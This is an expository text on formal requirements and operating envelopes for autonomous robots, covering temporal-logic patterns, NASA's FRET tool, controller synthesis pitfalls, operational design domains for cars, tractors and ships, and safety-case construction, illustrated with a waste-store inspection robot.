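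To evaluate the catalogue, two of the researchers separately translated 436 requirements, nearly all from existing robot programs, into patterns. At least one of them found that 66 did not fit, so the team added patterns. Of the other 370, at least one researcher marked 102 as ambiguous. Neither noticed any ambiguity in another 156, but they chose different patterns for them. They agreed on the remaining 112, or 30% of the 370, although both had helped design the catalogue. Translating requirements into a shared set of patterns lets two people discover that they have read an English sentence differently, though it does not make the sentence itself clear.

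The team also collected 1,251 existing formulas and reported that the patterns could produce 92% of them. That figure is generous, because only 424 of the 1,216 formulas from the main source matched the original patterns or simple combinations of them. The formulas counted as covered also include 442 that match variants added during the evaluation, 129 that match after rewriting, and 127 plain statements about the starting state, which contain no temporal operator. In a more practical test, the team worked with Bosch and PAL Robotics to write five scenarios, such as fetching supplies in a hospital, and real robots carried out the resulting plans.

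Patterns from one field need adapting for another. Etumi and colleagues collected 116 requirements for space robots. Of these, 41 fitted existing patterns unchanged and 52 needed a variation, often because a rule applied only in one mode of operation. They added five patterns, including one for keep-out zones and one for restoring a lost connection. The reconnection pattern uses weak until because a robot cannot guarantee a response from the other end. Almost all the specialists they interviewed said there were no patterns for handling errors or recovering from failures, which are essential in a hazardous environment.

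### FRET's restricted English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into temporal logic. Each sentence has up to seven fields in a fixed order, but only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mode in which the rule applies | In inspectionMode |
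| Condition | What brings the rule into force | upon lowCharge |
| Component | Part of the system that must obey | Robot |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How reliably it must obey | with probability ≥ 0.99 |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 15 minutes |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy atEntrance |

The keywords have exact meanings that may differ from what a casual reader expects. "Upon" refers to the moment when a condition becomes true, while "whenever" covers every moment at which it is true. If a requirement gives no timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so "Camera shall satisfy distance ≥ 0.5" lets the camera come closer than half a metre as long as it is at least that far away at some moment. An engineer who wants the distance kept throughout has to write "always".

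Etumi and colleagues wrote two real rules in this form that resemble those of the waste-store robot. Int-Ball2, a free-flying camera robot on the International Space Station, returns to its dock when its battery is low. Their version of this rule requires it to enter recharge mode at the next moment, but does not require it to reach the dock. Astrobee, another free-flying robot on the station, must stay out of keep-out zones "whenever moving". Taken literally, this would let Astrobee stay in a zone once it had stopped.

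### Grasping space debris

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, applied FRET to existing software for a robot arm that grasps the nozzle of a spent rocket motor and pulls it closer. They started from two requirements, that the spacecraft grasp the target at the best point and that it not collide with the target, and broke these down into a list of 20. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes an architecture for robots in safety-critical work, also uses FRET to turn a safety requirement into LTL.

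The researchers checked some of the requirements by proof before the software ran. They rewrote two components in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and stated what each part assumes and guarantees. The prover confirmed, for example, that the chosen grasp is one of those calculated and has the best angle score, and that a warning flag is set when there is no grasp. These proofs apply to the Dafny version, which differs from the Python code the robot runs. The team had to replace Python library functions with simplified ones, and Dafny uses exact numbers where a computer would round them.

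One proof shows how software can satisfy a requirement but defeat its purpose. The camera produces a cloud of points in space, and a filter removes those too far away to belong to the nozzle. One requirement is that the cloud must never be empty. To prove this, the team changed the filter so that if it would remove every point, it passes on the original cloud instead. The cloud is then never empty, but whenever the filter passes on the original, the cloud consists entirely of the background that the filter was supposed to remove.

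The team also generated runtime monitors from eight of the formal requirements. In this study the monitors read log files after each run, so they could detect a violation but not prevent it. To test them, the researchers reduced the grip force from the required 180 newtons to 40. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations.

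The system met all the monitored requirements in simulation. On the physical testbed, it failed two of them without any deliberate fault. The gripper could not always reach its maximum force of 180 newtons, and the arm's safety mode shortened the pull. The team then used experiments and similar real cases to change the required force to 100–180 newtons and reduce the minimum pull. Changing a requirement to suit the hardware is reasonable if the new figure is still safe, but the change has to be validated as carefully as the original.

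The testbed also left gaps. The mission requires the target to be motionless before contact, and the researchers met this requirement by not moving the target. A mission in orbit would need a way to find out whether the debris was moving.

### Model checking and synthesis

Given a formula and a model of the robot's program and surroundings, a model checker explores every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the formula always holds or returns a run that breaks it. If the waste-store robot checked its charge only before leaving each point, the model checker would return a run in which the charge falls below the limit on the way to point 2 and the robot takes the reading there before turning back. Testing might miss this for months, because it happens only if the charge crosses the limit during the drive.

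The number of states grows quickly as a model includes more detail. A model with 50 places, 8 combinations of stored readings and 10 levels of charge has 4,000 states. Adding ten obstacles that may each be present or absent multiplies that by 1,024, to about 4.1 million, so engineers have to simplify the model.

Synthesis constructs a controller from the formula. The software treats the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings, and searches for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the surroundings do within the stated assumptions. For unrestricted LTL, the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Robotics tools therefore often accept only a restricted form called GR(1), in which assumptions about the surroundings imply guarantees about the robot. Conner and colleagues used GR(1) to generate controllers that flew a real quadcopter.

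A synthesised controller needs no separate proof that it satisfies the formula, but as Quartey points out, it is correct only relative to the formula, the way the formula's terms correspond to real objects, and the model of what the robot's actions do.

### Missions that no controller can achieve

If debris can permanently block the waste store's main aisle, no controller can guarantee that the robot returns to the entrance. Engineers call such a mission unrealisable. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) describes methods in which synthesis fails if and only if no suitable controller exists, and extracts a minimal explanation of the failure so that the engineer knows which clauses to reconsider. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017), the robot works out how changes in its surroundings could prevent it from completing its mission,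 identifies the assumptions it needs about those surroundings, and asks the user to confirm or reject them.

Requirements can also be impossible to meet because they contradict one another. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Two others, for incomplete speech or loud background noise, required it to use several means of communication before confirming. Each rule is sensible alone, but the robot cannot always obey both when these situations coincide. The checks also showed that the starting conditions were underspecified in four of the six groups of requirements. The waste-store formula has the same gap because it doesn't require the robot to start outside the marked zone, and a robot that starts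 inside has already violated the third clause.

If a mission is impossible, the site can weaken it. For example, the robot could stop and switch on its beacon if the way back is blocked. The site can also accept a probability of success instead of a guarantee. *Safe Mission Planning under Dynamical Uncertainties* (Lu and Kamgarpour, 2020) considers a robot that must visit two places and reach an exit while a fire or toxic gas spreads unpredictably. The planner searches for the route with the highest probability of completing the mission safely. The site then has to decide what probability is high enough, because the formula cannot determine that.

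The third repair is to add an assumption, such as G F clear, which means that whenever the aisle is blocked, it eventually clears. This is often the most convenient repair, but it also introduces a danger.

### Formulas satisfied for the wrong reason

An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The rule "if the radio link is up, then the robot transmits its readings" is therefore true even if the link is never up during the mission. A model checker would report that the rule is satisfied, although the site would receive no readings.

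Other formulas are true whatever happens. One requirement in the debris study is that the software generate several candidate grasping points. Its formal version requires the number of grasps to be at least zero, which an empty list satisfies.

The problem is worse when the robot itself makes the assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a six-cell maze. The first must keep visiting two opposite corners. Its specification assumes that the second will keep visiting the other two, and so will not block the middle permanently. A standard synthesis tool produced a controller that parks the first robot permanently in one of the second robot's corners. The second robot can then no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the first robot has no further obligations. Similarly, the waste-store robot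 could block the aisle permanently by stopping in it, and would then never have to return.

Before synthesis, engineers can test whether the robot could win the game by forcing an assumption to fail. Conner and colleagues do this by replacing everything the robot must achieve with an impossible goal, so that it can win no other way. Majumdar and colleagues changed the synthesis method so that the controller must always leave the surroundings able to fulfil the assumptions. Their method produces the cooperative behaviour in the maze, and its worst-case computing time grows at the same rate as the standard method's.

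A controller may satisfy its formula and still never finish its job. Conner and colleagues compared ways of writing the rules for actions that can fail and be retried. Some produced such controllers, which could enter loops from which the goal was unreachable. The team now searches each controller for these loops before turning it into a runnable program.

### A correct formula for the wrong requirement

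None of these checks can show whether the formula expresses what the site needs. A requirement in the debris study sets a minimum distance of 1 cm between the grasp and the edge of the nozzle, but the formal version makes the distance exactly 1 cm, so a grasp 1.5 cm from the edge would meet the English requirement but violate the formula. The study also gives the pulling distance in metres in its list of requirements and in centimetres in its discussion. The formula contains the numbers 0.3 and 0.5 without units, so no check of the logic could reveal which unit was meant.

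Vague words cause a different problem, because someone has to choose figures for them. In the dressing study, "timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The figures came from an expert's experience of laboratory experiments. The requirements are now precise enough to test, but a robot that misses one potential collision in ten would pass, and deciding whether that is safe is part of validation.

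The best protection is review by people who know the work. In the dressing study, an expert in the task and an expert in FRET both checked every formal requirement. FRET also draws a diagram of what each sentence means, so a reviewer does not have to read the logic.

### Expertise and use in industry

Writing requirements in a formal language takes time and skill. Two researchers spent ten weeks on the dressing robot's requirements, with about ten hours of clarification from the task expert. They reduced the original 146 requirements to 117 because some expressed the same rule. The ten weeks did not include verifying the robot's software. The researchers found contradictions in the requirements that would have been more expensive to discover in a working robot. However, some of the automatic checks ran out of time, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not report whether their proposed repair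 removed the contradictions.

Patterns and restricted English reduce the need to write formulas by hand, and language models can translate ordinary instructions into temporal logic. Someone must still notice when "eventually" is too weak or an assumption is unsafe. Noticing such errors requires less mathematics than proving a program correct, but more than most robot operators know.

Industry has adopted these methods only in part. FRET has a large, NASA-backed user community, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), and Chakraborty and colleagues cite applications in aerospace, robotics and medical devices. But the 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues says that some techniques well known in academia are still not regularly used in practice. Many developers also start thinking about verification late. The debris system was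 almost complete when its team began to verify it, and the verification went well partly because the software was modular and the team was willing to change it.

A site does not have to formalise the whole mission. For the waste store, the clauses on the marked zone and on turning back would be worth formalising first, because they are short and a violation could mean losing the robot. The mission's purpose and list of hazards can stay in English, so that the people who run the store can read and correct them.

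## Describing the conditions in which a robot may operate

A formal requirement can forbid the waste-store robot from entering the marked zone, and a proof can show that the robot's software meets that requirement. But the proof depends on the wheels gripping the floor and the camera producing a usable image. If a pipe leaks or the lights fail, the robot may slide into the zone even though its software has no fault. Engineers therefore describe the operating envelope, the conditions and robot states within which they claim that a system is safe.

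### The operational design domain of a road vehicle

The conditions in which a self-driving car is designed to operate are usually called its operational design domain (ODD). The standard SAE J3016 introduced the term in 2016, as Fjortoft and Rødseth note in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (2020). An ODD lists the limits of place, time and surroundings within which designers intend the automation to work, including the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent.

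SAE J3016 divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that the ODD matters most from Level 3 upwards, where the system does all the driving. A Level 4 car might drive itself only in one area or in certain weather, while a Level 5 car must cope with any road conditions a human driver could manage.

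The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reviewed more than 50 sources to build a taxonomy of the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate, known as its operational design domain (ODD). It also published sample ODDs for particular features, such as automated highway driving. A car with several of these features can have several ODDs. Shakeri's *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites other taxonomies from the University of Waterloo (2018), an industry consortium (April 2020) and the British Standards Institution (August 2020). The international standard, ISO 34503, followed in August 2023.

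ASAM OpenODD, a format that both people and software can read, follows the definitions in SAE J3016 and ISO 34503. It groups conditions under three headings:

- **Scenery:** types of road and infrastructure. In the waste store, this would be the floor, the aisles and the containers.
- **Environment:** weather and lighting. The store's equivalents are light, dust and temperature. Radiation would go here too, though anyone who starts from a road taxonomy will probably have to add it.
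- **Dynamic objects:** vehicles, pedestrians and anything else that may move.

Some limits depend on one another, so a separate range for each condition is not enough. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between them its ontology. For example, a car's smallest turning circle depends on its speed. Similarly, the waste-store robot might manage a 5° slope on dry concrete but only 2° on damp concrete. Two separate limits of "up to 5°" and "dry or damp" would wrongly allow a damp 5° slope.

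Whoever writes an ODD also has to decide how to treat conditions that the list does not mention. In OpenODD's restrictive mode, anything unlisted is outside the ODD, and in its permissive mode anything unlisted is inside. If the waste store's list omits smoke, using the permissive mode amounts to claiming that the robot is safe in smoke. The restrictive mode is more cautious, but it can make the list very long.

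### From capabilities to scenarios

SACE, the University of York guidance, uses the term operational domain model (ODM) for the same idea in any autonomous system. In its first stage, developers define three things, starting with the system's autonomous capabilities. They take these from a written concept of the system, such as a set of use cases, which they agree with the people the system affects. Where a person monitors the system or shares the work, the definition must state who is responsible for what. The waste-store robot chooses its next point, drives, measures and decides when to turn back, while a person opens the door and charges the battery.

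The next step is the ODM, which explicitly states the assumptions developers always make about when, where and in what conditions a system will work. If it leaves something out, the robot may meet situations that nobody considered during development. Hawkins and colleagues stress that the ODM must also cover "non-mission interactions", which are encounters with things unrelated to the robot's job, such as a ventilation fan or a forgotten bucket in the waste store.

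Developers then validate the ODM by checking its scope and level of detail, and they record the results. They usually have to go back and forth between the ODM and the capabilities. For instance, if the robot cannot read its floor markers in dim light, they can fit lamps or restrict the ODM to well-lit aisles.

The third part is the operating scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. In one SACE example, the opening scene is an office corridor with furniture, artificial light, a robot and staff. In the scenario, the robot and a person approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions, and neither can see the other until they are very close. An ODM could list both corners and people without revealing this problem.

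Experienced people with different backgrounds review the scenarios to validate them. A fixed format reduces ambiguity, and simulations can help reviewers picture the scenarios. Developers can also check the scenarios against field data from systems already in operation. The first robot of its kind has no such data, so logs from its period under remote control are probably the nearest substitute.

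The stage ends with a written argument that the ODM includes every element that could affect safety, that it describes each one in suitable detail, and that the relevant scenarios are complete and correct. Completeness is hard to show because a scenario may be missing even if reviewers can't name one. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment.

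### How much detail to include

Hawkins and colleagues say that an ODM for an office robot should list walls and doors along with what they are made of, because lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect a wall made of glass or other translucent material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would list children and adults separately, because the differences between them affect safety.

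The right level of detail depends on the system. A robot that finds walls by touch doesn't need to distinguish glass from brick. Nobody can tell which differences matter until they know how the sensors work, which is one reason the ODM changes as the design develops.

An ODM can also be too detailed. Ten elements with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and ten with six values each give about 60 million. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the number of combinations can make any analysis based on the ODM intractable.

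Felske and colleagues limit the work of describing an ODD by adding detail only where a scenario shows that it is needed. The ODD as a whole is restrictive, so it excludes anything the developer doesn't mention. Once the developer mentions an element, however, the ODD includes every variety of it until the developer narrows it. For example, "tractors" covers every tractor, but the developer can narrow this to green tractors, and then to green tractors under 200 kW. A developer who lists "walls" without narrowing the term has therefore claimed that the robot is safe around glass walls.

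Their main example is an imaginary tractor that cultivates fields by itself. Its first ODD covers all of Europe in any dry weather. They then write short scenarios and compare each with the list. A field in the foothills of the Alps leads them to limit the slope to 10%. A snow-covered field leads them to exclude snow and frozen ground, and dense fog leads them to require at least 50 m of visibility. They also narrow the region from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on every European environment would be too complex.

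One change is less convincing. In another scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue, and the imagined software might mistake them for a tree. Felske and colleagues therefore exclude people 2 m tall or more from the ODD. The ODD then accurately reflects what the tractor can detect, but the exclusion doesn't keep tall people out of the field. Unless a fence or a supervisor does that, the tractor will be outside its ODD whenever a tall person walks in, and it won't detect that it is.

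The method stops when nobody can think of another scenario that would change the ODD. The tractor example uses six scenarios, and Felske and colleagues describe their examples as highly simplified. An ODD for a production machine would need many more, and the result would still depend on who proposed the scenarios.

### Machines that change their own surroundings

Unlike a car, which leaves the road largely unchanged, a farm machine is meant to change the field it works in. Felske and colleagues therefore add a fourth heading, process, to OpenODD's three. Each process entry gives a starting condition, a trigger and an end condition. For example, crop height falls from 70 cm to 20 cm when the cutter bar reaches the crop. The machine also creates dust, which can blind its own sensors or those of another machine in the same field.

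Clean-up work at a nuclear site has the same difficulty. A robot that cuts up old pipes produces dust and leaves debris on the floor, and it may expose material that raises the dose rate. An ODM that described the room only as it was before work began would soon be out of date. The waste-store robot only takes measurements, so its surroundings should change much less.

A mining industry standard for collision-prevention systems covers dust, lighting and terrain, as well as what the vehicle is doing, such as reversing or starting up. With a NATO standard for ground vehicles, users can calculate the probability that a vehicle can cross a piece of terrain, and can label the terrain data as measured, inferred or notional. A radiation map could carry similar labels, since a dose rate measured last week deserves more trust than one calculated from old records.

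### Ships and the people who supervise them

A description of the surroundings does not show who is in control. This may not matter for a fully self-driving car, but most autonomous ships will share control with people on board or ashore. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, give three reasons for sharing control. Ships are expensive and can do great damage, which justifies paying for a control centre. Most merchant ships are slow and have room to manoeuvre, so an operator has time to understand a situation and step in. Software can model the weather and the coastline, but it cannot predict with certainty what the person steering another ship will do. This last reason seems to apply to cars as well.

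They therefore extend the ODD into what they call an operational envelope, which has two parts. The first is the set of states the ship may be in, including external conditions, such as wind and traffic, and the ship's own condition, such as its engine, sensors and stability. The second assigns each function to people, automation or both. The assignment must cover every state without overlaps, so that it is always clear who is navigating.

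The envelope must also allow time for a handover. Rødseth and his co-authors compare the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe (the response deadline, T_DL) with the longest time an operator may need to reach the controls and understand the situation (T_MR). An operator can safely leave the controls only if T_DL > T_MR. If the automation can guarantee five minutes, that is enough for a crew who are awake and need about one minute, but not for a crew who are asleep and need 20. If different functions have different deadlines, the shortest one applies to the whole ship. The waste-store robot has no operator when a wall cuts the radio link, so it must be able to stay safe by itself for as long as the link is down.

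A general envelope could also make approval easier. Rødseth and colleagues examined six sets of guidelines, and five required the ship's specific area of operation as part of the basis for approval, so a ship that moved to a new area might need a costly new approval. They reduce the 20 legs and port operations of a return voyage between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim to six general use cases. If every use case on a new route lies within one of the approved ones, the old approval can in principle carry over. The comparison covers only the variables on the list, so if nobody included sea ice because the first route had none, it would not reveal sea ice on the second.

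The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is non-mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to come into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*.

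The code, whose text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses both terms. Each autonomous or remotely operated function has an ODD, and the ship has an operational envelope that includes all of them. One system can therefore leave its ODD while the ship stays inside its envelope, which the code calls a degraded state. For example, if fog prevents a ship's cameras from working properly, the ship may still be able to continue safely on radar. The envelope must also include how people and systems divide the tasks. If the ship leaves the envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers defined and assessed in advance, and contingency plans apply if that is not enough. Unlike the proposal by Rødseth and colleagues, the code makes the geographic area part of the envelope.

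Software that doesn't control a vehicle can also need defined operating conditions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes operational design domains (ODDs) for general-purpose AI models. She argues that nobody can assess the risks of these models without an ODD, because the models have too many possible applications.

### Deriving the conditions from data

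Experts write most ODDs early in development, and they may not foresee how conditions interact. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published a method in January 2026 that derives the ODD from recorded data. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as speed and altitude. Their program works in five steps:

1. It sets aside some of the good records for later and merges near-duplicates among the rest.
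2. It places a bell-shaped curve on each remaining record, with a value of 1 at the record that falls towards 0 further away. The curves are wider where records lie close together and narrower where a record is isolated.
3. It combines the curves into a single score for any condition x: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)). If two records give x values of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
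4. If some records are known to lie outside the ODD, it keeps narrowing the most influential curves until the score at each of those records falls below a set maximum.
5. It uses the records from step 1 to choose a threshold. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold, which the program sets so that no more than a chosen share of future good records, such as 10%, should fall outside.

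The simplest alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. It wrongly includes any gap in the middle. In a test with two separate discs, the method's region scored 0.855 for overlap with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, and the hull scored 0.488. On a ring, the hull scored slightly higher, at 0.898 against 0.892, but its errors lay deeper inside the forbidden hole.

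In a test with five parameters, the method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the true region when the threshold was fixed at 0.5. With the threshold from step 5, it rejected at least 93.6% of outside points in tests on three shapes, including the five-parameter one.

The most realistic test used two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Earlier research had defined the ODD of each part, so the team could check the method's results against it. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the relevant ODD. But with a threshold that allowed the method to exclude 10% of good records, it recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either.

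The team also removed from the vertical data a dangerous region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from closest approach. The convex hull accepted 55% of test points from this region, while the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% once the program had records labelled as outside the ODD.

These results show that the method can reproduce a region from good examples of it, but not that the region is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that the derived ODD reflects where the data are dense, so it includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and omits safe ones that nobody recorded. They have not tested how the method performs when records are mislabelled or conditions change after development. They offer it as a supplement to expert knowledge.

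An expert can exclude fire from the robot's permitted conditions in the waste store without any data. A program that derives those conditions from the logs would include fire if someone had once driven the robot past one and nobody had labelled that record. The experts' list and the program's may be most useful where they disagree. If the experts list a condition that never appears in the logs, the site should test the robot in it. If the logs contain a condition the experts left out, either their list is too narrow or someone has been using the robot beyond its limits.

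### Conditions for the inspection robot

The table gives illustrative limits for the waste-store robot.

| Condition | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Concrete with steps of at most 2 cm; slope up to 5° if dry, 2° if damp; no standing water | Survey before the mission; tilt sensor during it |
| Lighting | At least 50 lux on the floor ahead, including the robot's own lamps | Light sensor |
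| Dose rate | At most 15 Gy per hour at the robot | Radiation detector, running throughout |
| People present | None | Locked door and entry log |
| Radio link | At least 1 Mbit/s at the entrance before the start; no minimum inside the store | Link test at the entrance |

Under the mission definition, the robot must turn back at a reading above 10 Gy per hour, but the limit of its operating envelope is 15. If both were 10, the robot would already be outside its envelope when it began its return, and no safety claim would cover the drive back. The gap also allows for measurement error, such as a low reading taken too far from a leaking container.

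The robot has no sensor to check the limit on people, which is acceptable here because the site can lock the door, as a farmer cannot do with a field. The safety claim therefore depends on the lock. A site that wanted workers and the robot in the store together would need a different operating envelope and probably a different robot.

Specifying "no minimum" for the radio link inside the store is also a strong claim, because the robot must then be able to handle every condition in the table without help.

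### Limits on the robot's own speed and force

All the limits in the table concern the robot's surroundings. The robot can measure some of these conditions and respond to them, but it cannot, for example, dry a wet floor. Its controller can, however, directly set its speed and force. SACE describes the operating context in the ODM and puts the requirements and constraints on how the system operates within that context in a later document, the safe operating concept.

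A limit on a robot's behaviour can refer to how that behaviour affects others. In an example from Khlaaf, a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². Limiting the waste-store robot's push to 100 newtons would prevent it from sliding a 200 kg drum across a concrete floor, which takes several hundred newtons.

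The two kinds of limit must still be compatible. Suppose the robot takes half a second to react and brakes at 0.5 m/s². At its maximum speed of 0.3 m/s it needs 24 cm to stop, and at 1 m/s it would need 1.5 m. If dust cuts the range of its sensors to 1 m, the robot can still stop in time at 0.3 m/s but not at 1 m/s. If a damp floor halves the braking, its stopping distance at 0.3 m/s grows to 33 cm.

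Engineers can often widen the range of surroundings in which a robot may operate by slowing it down. The mission then takes longer, which in a radioactive store also increases the robot's radiation dose.

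## How a safety case depends on the mission definition

Listing a robot's operating limits amounts to claiming that it is safe within them. The safety case has to justify that claim for a particular mission, so the people preparing it need both the limits and the mission in writing.

### Safety inside and outside the defined context

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues set out an argument whose top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two narrower claims support it: that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and that it remains sufficiently safe outside that context. The operating context consists of the system's autonomous capabilities, its operational domain model (ODM) and its operating scenarios.

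Both claims depend on the same boundary. If nobody has written down which aisles the waste-store robot may use or what dose rates it may face, nobody can tell which claim covers a given situation. The site would then have to argue that the robot is safe anywhere, doing anything, which no amount of evidence could support. A vague limit such as "good lighting" also causes trouble, because the developer and the inspector may disagree about whether a test at 30 lux took place inside the context.

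To support the claim that the robot is safe inside the context, the safety case must show that the developers have dealt with every hazardous scenario and that the robot satisfies its safe operating concept, the requirements that keep those scenarios under control. It also needs evidence that the documents behind the argument are good enough, for example that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. Many of SACE's argument patterns concern this kind of confidence, so a large part of a safety case is about definitions and not directly about the robot.

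### Hazardous scenarios

SACE's second stage identifies hazardous scenarios, each combining an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the robot. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a robot is following a planned path, a static object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.

Engineers find such scenarios by breaking each operating scenario into steps and marking the points where the robot has to choose. They list its options at each point and combine them with the true state of the world and the robot's belief about that state. The waste-store robot has to choose after it takes a reading at point 2, because the mission definition requires it to turn back if the reading is above 10 Gy per hour.

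| Actual dose rate at point 2 | Robot's reading | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Above 10 | Drive on to point 3 | Hazardous: the robot may fail in the store |
| Above 10 | Above 10 | Return to the entrance | Safe if the route is clear |
| Above 10 | Above 10 | Stop and wait | Hazardous: the robot goes on absorbing radiation |
| Above 10 | Below 10 | Drive on to point 3 | Hazardous: the robot may fail in the store |
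| Below 10 | Above 10 | Return to the entrance | Safe, but a reading is missing |
| Below 10 | Below 10 | Drive on to point 3 | Safe |

One hazardous scenario for this robot is therefore:

- **Operating scenario:** the robot has measured at point 2 and is choosing its next task.
- **Environment state:** the dose rate at point 2 is above 10 Gy per hour.
- **Decision:** the robot drives on to point 3.

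This scenario appears twice in the table because it can have two causes. The decision-making program may ignore a correct reading, or the reading may be too low, as when the robot stops 25 cm too far from a leaking container and records 7.7 instead of 12. Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of the scenario because that belief is only a possible cause.

The outcomes in the table come from the mission definition. If the definition required the robot to halt at a high dose rate, "stop and wait" would be the correct decision.

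### From a scenario to a test

The third stage turns each hazardous scenario into requirements on behaviour that can be observed from outside the robot. For this scenario, the requirement might be: "When the dose rate at a measuring point exceeds 10 Gy per hour, the robot shall take no more readings and shall reach the entrance within 15 minutes."

The safe operating concept also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which can be hard to agree on. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation on self-driving cars in which none of the three standards offered received a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver.

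In the fourth stage, engineers break each requirement down for the robot's subsystems and explain why the smaller requirements together preserve the intent of the larger one. Recording a link between them is not enough. Suppose the positioning software has to stop the robot within 10 cm of the marked point, and the decision-making program has to turn back at a reading above 10. If the source is 1 m from the point and the robot stops 10 cm too far away, the reading is 83% of the correct value. A true level of 12 appears as 9.9, so the robot drives on and violates its overall requirement, even though both subsystems have met theirs.

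The engineers could lower the program's threshold to 8.2. A robot 10 cm too far away would then turn back at a true level of 10, but one that stopped 10 cm too close would turn back at about 6.7, not far above the forecast of 5. If that cost the site too many readings, it would need more precise positioning. With the lower threshold, the chain from scenario to test is:

| Step | Waste-store robot |
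|---|---|
| Hazardous scenario | After measuring a point where the dose rate is above 10 Gy per hour, the robot drives on to the next |
| Requirement on the robot | Take no more readings; reach the entrance within 15 minutes |
| Requirements on subsystems | Stop within 10 cm of the point; choose the return task at a reading above 8.2 |
| Test | In a mock-up, simulate a level just above 10 at the point, stop the robot 10 cm too far away, and check that it returns in time |

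Traceability means being able to follow this chain in both directions. If the site changes the turn-back level, engineers can find the requirements and tests that depend on it. If a test fails, they can find out which hazard is no longer under control.

The fifth stage covers the design. Backup parts help only if they do not share the same weakness. Two identical laser scanners could both miss a glass wall, so the second sensor should work differently.

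The sixth stage looks for hazards that the design itself introduces, since a robot can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues describe a shuttle bus whose cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, which could bring it too close to the footpath. To find such failures, engineers go through each part of the design with prompts such as "less" (the robot detects fewer objects than are there) and "intermittent". Another prompt, "erroneous but credible", fits the reading of 7.7, because nothing about that number looks wrong. If a mitigation changes the design, the engineers have to repeat the analysis.

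Stage 7 deals with operation outside the defined context, and Stage 8 is verification. The test plan has to show that the tests cover every safety requirement, enough combinations of conditions in the ODM, the operating scenarios, and rare events with serious consequences. It also has to show that the test environment is sufficiently like the real one. Measuring the coverage requires an ODM and a set of scenarios.

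### What a run of successful missions can show

Suppose the waste-store robot completes n missions without a failure. If the chance of failure on each mission is p, and the missions are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. 300 missions without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such missions.

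The count depends on the mission definition, which determines whether an early return counts as a failure.

The bound also applies only to missions from the same population as the tests. Suppose 30 of the 300 missions went through a damp aisle and the rest stayed on dry concrete. If the site adds a fourth point and every mission must then use the damp aisle, only those 30 are relevant, and the bound rises to about 10%. If none of the 300 used that aisle, the tests provide no bound on the failure rate there.

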